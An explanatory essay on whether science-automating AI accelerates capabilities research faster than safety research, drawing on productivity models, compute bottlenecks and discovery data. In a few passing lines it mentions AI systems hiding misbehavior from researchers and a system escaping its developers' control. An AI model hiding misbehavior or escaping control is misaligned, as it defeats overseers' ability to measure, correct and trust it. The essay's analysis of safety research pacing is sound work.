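# How AI that automates science could change the relative pace of AI capabilities and AI safety research

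## What is being compared, and why the order of progress matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of scientific research, including reading papers, proposing hypotheses, writing code, running experiments, proving theorems and drafting articles. Science-automating AI is AI that does such work across many fields, with or without a person directing it. One of those fields is AI research itself, where some researchers try to make AI systems more capable and others try to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Automation can speed up both kinds of work, but not necessarily equally. The order of progress matters because developers may build systems they do not yet know how to control if capabilities research advances faster than safety research. Faster progress on safety may instead produce control methods before developers build the systems that require them.

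### Tools, agents, and AI that works on AI

Most AI in science still automates one task at a time, according to Ross King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence, and a public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. But people chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success. King does not count such a model as a scientist, however valuable its predictions.

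A research agent takes on a whole project. An early example is Adam, a laboratory robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran those experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. The AI Scientist, a software system from 2024, goes from an idea through code and analysis to a finished manuscript and a simulated peer review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, grades such systems from L0, where the AI only assists, to L4, where the results of one step shape the next. It also notes that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment. A high autonomy grade is therefore weak evidence that the research is good.

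AI can also work on AI research, as a single-task tool or as an agent. This use differs from others because its output can go into the next, stronger model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where participants from leading AI companies confirmed that they already use their best models to build better ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this work AI performs. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 but ran none of the measured work fully on its own, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

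Automation is uneven across tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, the project's contributors rated how independently AI worked on each part of it. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4 of 5, at which AI works alone toward objectives that people set. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms was generally at level 2 and never rose above 3.

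### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists three parts of safety research: alignment, which tries to give an AI system the goals its developers intended; interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings; and the testing and evaluation of models.

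The common label "AI R&D" can hide the difference between capabilities and safety research. Toner and colleagues use it for work that improves capabilities, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses it for capabilities, safety and security research together. Anyone who reads that AI has automated some percentage of "AI R&D" needs to know which meaning applies. Even then, the percentage alone doesn't show whether capabilities or safety research gained more.

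The branches also overlap in practice. Methods that make a model follow instructions reduce the chance that it does something its user did not want, and they also make it a better product. Toner and colleagues describe another shared method, having one language model grade the output of another, which companies use at massive scale to filter training data, train for safety and mark solutions to problems. Testing also belongs to both branches. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* counts it as safety research, while the workshop report lists designing benchmarks and capability evaluations among the ordinary tasks of building stronger AI.

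The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability and is hard to distinguish from capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw a usable line for rules that would limit capabilities work. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and chose to count doubtful cases as capabilities. That choice suits a limit because it leaves companies less room to relabel their work, but using it for measurement would make safety research look smaller than it is. Much work falls clearly on one side, so the comparison is still meaningful, but small measured differences between the branches are not very reliable.

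### Labor, compute and pace

Research labor is the thinking, coding and judging that people or AI systems put into research. Toner and colleagues divide it by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve resources. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments and fix bugs. The research group Epoch AI has broken AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

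The other main input is compute, the computing power supplied by specialized chips in data centers. Experiment compute is used for the experiments and training runs that test ideas. Inference compute runs finished models, including models that do research, so a company can now use it to get more research labor. Experiment compute is harder to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that it may be a strong complement to labor, in which case a shortage of it would hold back progress however many automated researchers a company ran. Research is compute-intensive when its output depends heavily on compute relative to labor.

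More labor therefore does not bring an equal rise in progress. Ryan Greenblatt, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, defines a threefold speed-up of labor as help that is worth as much to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster. His rough guess, from around the start of 2025, was that this would make overall AI progress only about 1.6 times faster. The calculation assumes that two fifths of progress comes from software and three fifths from elsewhere, mainly more hardware, which the extra labor does not speed up. It then takes a quarter off the software gain because experiments still need compute:

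2/5 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) + 3/5 = 1.6

With no such deduction the answer is 1.8, and with a deduction of half it is 1.4.

The speed-up factor of a field is its current rate of progress divided by its rate before AI contributed much. Because it measures progress, it is 1.6 in Greenblatt's example, not 3. The baseline also matters. AP (2026) reported that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, when AI was already doing some of the work.

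Relative pace is the speed-up in safety research divided by the speed-up in capabilities research. If capabilities research runs at three times its old pace and safety research at twice its old pace, the relative pace is two thirds. Each calendar year then brings three years of capabilities progress and two years of safety progress, measured at the old pace, so the gap grows by one year. If the speed-ups later double to six and four, the relative pace is still two thirds, but the gap grows by two years every calendar year.

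Whether the gap does harm depends on how much work each field has left. If, at the pace of research without AI, a dangerous kind of system is six years away and the methods to make it safe are five years away, the methods arrive a year early. If AI then makes capabilities research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, the system arrives after 24 months and the methods after 30, six months too late. In general, safety arrives first only if the relative pace is greater than the safety work remaining divided by the capabilities work remaining. In this example, that threshold is five sixths.

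Even an equal speed-up in both fields reduces the time available to adopt safety methods. If both fields run at three times their old pace, the methods still come first, but the margin shrinks from twelve months to four. Chan and colleagues point out that human and institutional responses to AI may not accelerate along with AI progress. A company that needs six months to adopt a new safety method would have had enough time before the speed-up, but not after it.

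### Why the order matters

The AI safety researcher Jan Wehner describes two futures that differ mainly in whether capabilities or safety research speeds up first. In the first, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster by 2030, and capabilities advance as much in one year as they did between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research still needs new concepts and lacks clear signs of progress, so it speeds up greatly only in 2032. In the second, AI helps solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability in 2030, while capabilities research depends mostly on more compute and gains little from extra labor. When capabilities research accelerates in 2032, the main safety problems are already solved.

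If AI sped up one branch of research tenfold two years before it sped up the other at all, the faster branch would gain 18 years of progress on the slower one, measured at the old pace.

Gan's model gives one reason why safety work is worth more when it is done early. In the model, some danger builds up with each month that people live with a system of a given capability, and some comes with each step to a stronger system. Safety knowledge scales down all later danger, so the same discovery protects more if it comes sooner. Gan assumes this rather than demonstrating it, but the assumption is plausible because a test for deception cannot help with a system that has already escaped control.

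The order of progress may be less clear, and may matter less, than this suggests. Wehner acknowledges that one advance in AI might speed up every research area at nearly the same time. His scoring of ten research areas favors capabilities overall, but it is based on present-day language models. Capabilities research has sometimes depended on a new idea, such as the transformer, the design behind those models, and AI that is poor at original ideas would be slow to produce the next one. Chan and colleagues argue that even if offensive capabilities arrive before defensive ones, the result could be stable if using the offensive capabilities would be catastrophic. Some scholars make this argument about nuclear weapons, though others dispute it. But this kind of deterrence depends on actors who fear retaliation, so it gives little reason to expect safety from an AI system that its own developers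 cannot control.

The related policy idea is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible, because there are many independent powers and no ban would be fully effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with destructive machines that copy themselves, a single breach could be fatal. People do have some power over how fast technologies arrive, and potentially over their order. For instance, they could promote vaccines, drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons.

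At that time, Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early. He argued that it would help people manage nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. Gan applies the same idea within AI and asks how much compute should move from capability research, or from customers, to safety. Bostrom also considered developments that help offense and defense equally to be neutral for security. By that standard, a training method that speeds up capability and safety research equally does not improve the order in which they advance.

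### Two opposing predictions

One prediction is that AI will speed up safety research more than capabilities research. AI makes research labor abundant, which should most help work that needs a lot of labor and little else. Safety research seems to fit that description. Anthropic has said that safety research usually doesn't need the large amounts of compute used to train a frontier model, IT之家 reported. In Greenblatt's example, tripling labor makes AI progress 1.6 times faster. If safety research got the same increase, and labor were all it needed, its speed-up factor would be 3 and its relative pace about 1.9 (3 divided by 1.6).

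The opposite prediction is that AI will speed up capabilities research more than safety research. One argument for it is that AI helps most where feedback quality is high, meaning that a researcher can tell quickly, cheaply and reliably whether an attempt worked. Someone trying to make training more efficient can check how much compute a model needs to reach a given score. Chan and colleagues argue that safety is harder to measure, partly because AI systems may try to hide misbehavior. King considers science well suited to AI because nature does not try to deceive scientists, but safety researchers cannot count on that advantage. Capabilities research also leads more directly to products that companies can sell, so they have a reason to give it more compute and better tools.

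Greenblatt expected his labor figures to apply only to digital research that is as measurable as AI research and for which developers have optimized their AI systems as much. If safety research is less measurable and AI systems are less optimized for it, AI might triple the labor behind capabilities but raise the labor behind safety by only 30 percent, for a relative pace of about 0.8. On these numbers, safety research would have to speed up by a factor of 1.6 to keep pace with capabilities research. People who expect cheap AI labor to favor labor-heavy safety work are predicting a larger speed-up than that, while those who expect AI to favor measurable, well-funded capabilities work are predicting a smaller one.

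## Whether AI has sped up science as a whole

By late 2026 AI had clearly increased the output of papers and code in some fields and sped up discovery in fewer, but there was little evidence that more discoveries were being put to use. These are separate measures because a field can produce more papers and code without making more discoveries, and new discoveries can go unused. A discovery here is any advance in public knowledge, such as a proof, a newly found software flaw or a faster algorithm. It is in use once other people rely on it, for instance when doctors prescribe a drug that came out of it.

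*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academics who use ChatGPT, reports that 98 percent of survey respondents expect AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that AI completes research tasks faster. But faster tasks do not speed up a whole project by the same factor.

### From faster tasks to faster projects

Suppose AI does a share p of the work on a project s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the accelerated part now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

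overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. If AI does 60 percent of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its old time, a speed-up of about 2.2. Making AI even faster can't take the speed-up past 2.5, because the other 40 percent of the work still takes as long as before. Widening AI's share of the work helps much more. If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times faster, the speed-up is about 5.3.

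The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks. In practice, people may have to spend extra time checking what AI produces, which adds to the slow part. They may also switch to problems where AI can do more of the work, which raises p.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of a gain at one stage of work carries over to the next. They studied software, where AI tools spread early, by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been less reliable because many apparent non-users were already using AI privately.

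The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raised the number of lines of code 17.3-fold. Commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, rose 2.8-fold. Pull requests, in which developers submit changes for colleagues to review and merge, rose 2.5-fold. Releases, the packaged versions of a program, rose only 1.3-fold. The agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741 percent but releases by only 20 percent.

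Under the simple formula, if a 17.3-fold speed-up of one task makes a whole project 1.3 times faster, that task made up about 24 percent of the work. This is a rough estimate because AI can write long-winded code, so seventeen times the lines may not be seventeen times the work. Demirer and colleagues fitted a more flexible model and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and 0.25 is low. In their model, as in the simple formula, even unlimited automation of an early stage brings only a finite gain.

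The gain shrank again once software reached the public. Since mid-2025, developers have released more new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but the number on SourceForge has changed little. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. They also could not observe software that companies write for internal use, and they warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

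### Papers and their authors

In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) cites the software study and looks for a similar pattern in research papers. Brand used records of nearly every paper posted over about 20 years on arXiv, a server where scientists share papers before or without journal publication, and the full text of about 70,000 of them. The yearly number of papers in arXiv's AI category more than quadrupled in recent years. In other fields, growth picked up only a little and only recently. The subject matter changed more, with over 40 percent of the computer science papers in the sample mentioning large language models or something similar.

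Papers also don't seem to contain more results, judging by the number of figures, tables and theorems. Researchers who were already posting papers before 2020 now appear on clearly more papers each year, but mostly because teams have grown. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, these researchers' output was roughly flat.

Brand also had AI agents review 4,800 proofs from different years. If mathematicians were using AI to check their work before posting it, the errors that a strong model can catch should have become rarer. The model makes some mistakes in its reviews, but the test depends only on how the error rate changes over time. Brand found that the rate had, if anything, risen in 2025, and some of the extra errors were simple algebra slips. Checking proofs with AI was apparently not yet widespread, even though it is easy and cheap.

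It is also possible that papers have become better instead of more numerous, that private laboratories have most of the gains, or that long projects are still unfinished. Brand doubts all three explanations and thinks it more likely that researchers have no attention to spare, that their habits suit a few good ideas a year, and that strong models still cost too much for individual scientists. Much of the data stops at the end of 2025, so the analysis provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

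Individual scientists who use AI seem more productive than those who don't. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The revised version of their study covers 1980 to 2025 and leaves out computer science and mathematics. They trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against labels from human experts, on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

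Hao and colleagues found that researchers who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for the others. These differences between people can exist without any speed-up of science. If productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI, that could explain why Hao and colleagues found a threefold gap while Brand found no jump in output per author. The gap persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which weakens this explanation. But they could not assign AI to scientists at random, and scientists with similar early careers can still differ in ways that affect their later productivity.

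The same study suggests a drawback, which is that using AI narrows the range of topics scientists study. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less area than samples of other papers, and were narrower in more than 70 percent of some two hundred subfields. Follow-on engagement between scientists was also 22 percent lower for AI research. The best explanation they found was that scientists use AI most where data is plentiful.

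Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics that science studies by 4.63 percent. This overstates their result, which compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers are under one percent of the total, so AI can hardly have narrowed science as a whole much so far. Most of the evidence also predates large language models. The most common methods in the sample include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are standard statistical tools, and the results for recent AI are preliminary.

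Language models may still narrow research in another way, by changing which problems scientists choose. In *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a physicist describes how he stopped struggling to make Claude work on the usual problems and let it look for ones that suited it. This produced a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these uses were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work toward questions they cared about. Choosing problems this way raises the share of work that AI can do, but some of the gain then comes from doing different science, which is hard to compare with doing the old science faster.

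### Discoveries in public records

In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, the evaluation group METR collected public records of discoveries over time, up to August 2026, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when the effects of AI might have become visible. It counted all discoveries, whether or not AI was credited, so that the totals would include discoveries by people who work faster with AI's help. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

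The sharpest change was in software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). The table gives METR's counts for cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The yearly rates are projections based on the pace of early 2026.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws with a recorded link to AI |
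|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | about 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | about 11 times | 27, of which 18 are confirmed AI discoveries |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | about 2.5 times | 26 |

Two of these series start from very low numbers, but the national and open-source databases rose too. By early August the US National Vulnerability Database already held as many entries for 2026 as for all of 2025. Recorded links to AI account for most of the rise for cURL and OpenSSL but little of it for Firefox and Microsoft. Finders may have used AI without saying so, or may have searched harder because they feared attackers would.

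Many, but not all, of the new flaws are minor. In cURL, the number rated above "low" rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026, although most of the flaws linked to AI were rated low. METR generally found less acceleration among more severe flaws.

It found even less change in the number of flaws that attackers exploit, which is a useful measure of whether anyone uses a discovery. VulnCheck, a company that tracks such attacks, counted 45 percent more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more flaws known to have been exploited. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the count of exploited flaws may still catch up.

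### Mathematics

In mathematics, output rose first. Authors posted 377 combinatorics papers on arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. Most of Brand's data predates this surge. Paper counts are also a poor measure of discovery, since a paper can contain a trivial result as easily as an important one.

METR therefore turned to lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. Nobody could have chosen those problems to suit AI. In the first eight months of 2026, AI helped to resolve three of them:

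- Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list, concerns when one can reverse certain maps built from polynomials.
- Liam Price and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem from a list of 100 kept by the mathematician Ben Green.
- OpenAI's Astra answered half of another problem on Green's list by constructing a non-sofic group, an algebraic object that nobody had been able to show exists.

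Mathematicians resolved just under two of Green's problems a year from 2019 to 2025. In 2026 they had resolved three by August, in part or in full, counting a further solution by Ma, Tang and Xu. That suggests acceleration, but the numbers are tiny. On a separate list of 78 problems in computational geometry, solutions have if anything become rarer, and none of the solvers credited AI.

The hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős left behind offer a larger sample, but the dates of their solutions are less reliable. The number of solutions rose in 2026, when AI was also credited with sharply more of them. But the number had also risen in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for that. The dates come from papers cited on a website about the problems, and the site's maintainer warns against using it to measure how quickly people are solving them.

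METR's description of mathematics as having accelerated "somewhat" looks too cautious after events in the autumn. In August, METR's researchers still counted six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one in 26 years. AI solved another in early September, according to a Quanta Magazine report linked in von Hippel (2026), *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also one of the seven. Two solutions are too few to establish a steady rate, but two in three months is much faster than one in 26 years.

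Von Hippel's own example comes from theoretical physics, his former field. He challenged AI companies to carry out a calculation in a simplified theory of particle interactions. He wanted a problem that was hard because it required a lot of computation, since nobody can know in advance how hard it is to find a new idea. Claude completed the calculation within about a month.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives a reason why mathematics should speed up early. The paper assumes that AI outdoes people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer, and examines what would still limit progress. In most sciences, people would still have to choose what to pursue, get access to physical equipment and validate the results. But in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, the search, the work and the decisive check can all happen inside a computer,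 so p in the formula can come close to 1. This applies only to the proof itself, because other people still have to understand a new theorem before they can use it in physics, engineering or alignment theory.

### Optimization

METR also followed seven series in which people try to make a computation faster or more efficient, and found no clear acceleration in them.

The case closest to AI research is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Training time has fallen by a factor of about 700 since 2019. Contestants credit AI with five improvements, which account for a fairly small part of the total speedup. Progress nearly stopped from January to August 2025 and has been regular since, so unacknowledged help from AI may have played some part. In a similar contest to train an image classifier,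 an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, which was not an unusually large improvement by historical standards.

The chess program Stockfish has gained about 675 Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, from software improvements since 2013, and still gains around 50 a year. Only one change is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6 percent faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13 percent faster in 2022, then 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent faster in the following years. No release from 2026 was available for comparison.

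For matrix multiplication, METR tracked an exponent that describes how fast the number of steps must grow as the matrices get larger. Mathematicians lowered the best proven value from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. People made six more improvements after 2010, but these lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713. AI has improved methods for matrices of particular sizes but has not lowered this exponent. METR also saw no speedup in the other two series, which track text compression and a library of planning problems.

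This is puzzling, because AI can find optimizations. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported using AI to improve on the best known results for all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. One reason may be that local gains do not add up to much. METR notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one part of the code behind Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. The bottleneck formula implies that this part originally took only about 5 percent of the training time.

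### Laboratory sciences

AI can shorten the thinking before an experiment and the analysis after it, but the experiment itself takes as long as the materials or organisms require. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and said they put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, doing the same work in 33 hours is a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

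Even this estimate may be high. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI. Codreanu also told Hall that 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

About 44 percent of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Where experiments are the bottleneck, more hypotheses lead to more discoveries only if they are better than the ones scientists would otherwise have tested. AI could still help a great deal by ranking hypotheses so that fewer experiments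 fail. But the scientists also reported a shift toward safer questions, which could make successful experiments less valuable.

Experiments are harder to automate than analysis. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI agents, told Hall that robots can carry out only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be very expensive. Validation is slow for a similar reason. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a newly designed protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does.

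In some cases AI can replace physical experiments. Biologists can often use AlphaFold's predictions instead of determining a protein's structure in the laboratory. This is possible because decades of earlier experiments supplied the training data, and no such data exist for many other questions in biology.

Clinical trials set a firmer limit on how much AI can speed up drug development. A trial that has to follow patients for two years takes at least two years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials. Even if AI did everything else instantly, development would be only about 1.7 times faster. Better predictions of which drugs will fail could still help by keeping those drugs out of trials. This would raise the number of useful drugs without making any single one arrive much sooner.

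### Why some fields sped up more than others

METR offers four candidate explanations for the differences it found, and they are not equally convincing for every field.

One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to improve chess programs. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing software flaws. The difference in spending probably explains part of the gap, but it fits the nanoGPT contest less well, since contestants there have spent heavily on AI and gained little so far.

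AI companies may also be making algorithmic discoveries at a growing rate and keeping them private. This is quite plausible for training methods, because a faster method is worth a lot to its owner, so the public record could understate acceleration inside those companies. It is less plausible for improvements to Stockfish or the matrix multiplication exponent, because a discoverer would gain more from publishing them.

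METR also suggests that poor data may hide acceleration in some fields. This could well apply to much of mathematics, and to biology, where no single number measures progress. But it can't explain the flat optimization series, which are some of the cleanest measurements in the study. For example, Stockfish's testers have every new version play 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine.

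That leaves the possibility that some problems are harder for AI than others, relative to how hard they are for people. The optimization series did not accelerate, even though a computer can easily check the answers to those problems and AI would be expected to do best on problems of that kind.

AI probably finds many software flaws partly because programmers have written decades' worth of code that nobody ever searched thoroughly. A new record in a mature contest is probably harder to achieve because it has to beat everything that earlier contestants found. METR leaves the reason for the difference open, and this explanation doesn't account for AI's success on mathematical problems that experts had worked on for decades.

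The speed-up also depends on which tasks scientists give AI. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data gathering takes an estimated 28.6 percent of researchers' time but appeared in only 11.5 percent of ordinary Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). If AI did everything except data gathering instantly, the formula would still cap the speed-up at 3.5 times.

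Anthropic's economists also modeled how much AI could increase research output. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), they found that output in statistics and computer science would be about twice as high with AI's current abilities, and up to 15 or 16 times as high if AI took over every step that isn't physical. They present these as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. In the simple formula, a ceiling of 16 corresponds to a field where AI can do all but about 6 percent of the work.

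Capabilities research and most safety research also happen largely on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. How much AI speeds up each field will depend more on other slow steps, such as running large experiments and judging whether a result is real. Public records so far are of little use for comparing the two, because the nanoGPT contest covers one small part of capabilities research and none of METR's series tracks progress in alignment or interpretability.

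## How research labor and compute combine

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running an AI experiment takes computing power, which every company has in limited supply. The gain from automating research labor therefore depends on how far labor can substitute for computing power in experiments. This may differ between capabilities and safety research.

Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that gives the output of an activity for each combination of inputs. In AI research, the output, Y, is the pace of progress, and the two main inputs are research labor, L, and experiment compute, K. If all three are scaled to equal 1 today, L = 10 means ten times today's research labor, and Y = 3 means three times today's pace of progress.

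### Two formulas

The Cobb–Douglas function multiplies the inputs together:

Y = L^a · K^(1−a)

The exponent a is labor's weight, a number between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, 1 percent more labor makes progress about 0.5 percent faster. If compute stays the same, ten times the labor makes progress 3.2 times faster, and a hundred times the labor makes it 10 times faster. Each further gain takes more labor than the last, but more labor can speed up progress without limit.

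Greenblatt has used this formula to update the rough estimate of 1.6 described earlier. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he puts labor's weight in AI research and development at about 0.55 and finds values as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. If a company's employees worked four times faster, its research would progress about 2.15 times faster at his central value, and between 1.5 and 2.6 times faster across the range. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

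The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is more general:

Y = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps output. Cobb–Douglas is the borderline case, σ = 1. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

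At σ = 0.5, ρ equals −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 / (a/L + (1 − a)/K)

With K = 1, this formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. Labor's weight, a, corresponds to the share of work that AI speeds up, and the compute term corresponds to the work that takes as long as before. If a is 0.5, no amount of labor can more than double the pace.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With a labor weight of 0.5, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, gives a ceiling of 2 at σ = 0.5, 4 at 0.67, 32 at 0.83 and 1,024 at 0.91. Economists' estimates of σ for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speedup in AI research to between 2 and 100 times. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 6.

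Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. Many economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could raise research labor a thousandfold. These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because producers find new methods that suit whichever input has become plentiful. AI researchers could do the same by relying on small experiments, or by improving the software around a model instead of the model itself. These are good reasons to distrust the low estimates, but Forethought's range of 0.83 to 1 is still a judgment.

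History is also evidence against a very low σ. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, and research labor perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If neither could replace the other, labor should by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra compute is almost worthless, yet companies still want much more of both. This argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of large experiments a company can run, because each one now takes far more compute than in 2012.

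### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Both formulas describe research effort at a single moment. To turn effort into progress, one also has to allow for diminishing returns. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the improvement of AI algorithms with this equation:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, F is a CES function of compute and labor, and θ is a constant.

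The exponent λ is 1 or less, to account for people duplicating each other's efforts when they work on the same problem at the same time, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ were 0.7, for example, ten times the research effort would bring only about five times the progress. It therefore matters whether AI supplies more researchers or faster ones. One researcher working at ten times normal speed sees the result of each step before choosing the next, while ten researchers at normal speed must choose many of their steps without knowing what the others will find. Redwood Research rates a company with X times as many staff well below one whose staff work X times faster.

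The exponent φ measures how past progress affects later progress. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the same effort brings a smaller percentage improvement each time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

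Economists sum up these effects in a number called r, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, better algorithms amount to a larger research workforce. In that case, progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and slows if r is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation if nothing else held it back. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives a lower estimate of 1.07, with an uncertainty range from 0.45 to 2.52, and cites 0.83 for computer chess.

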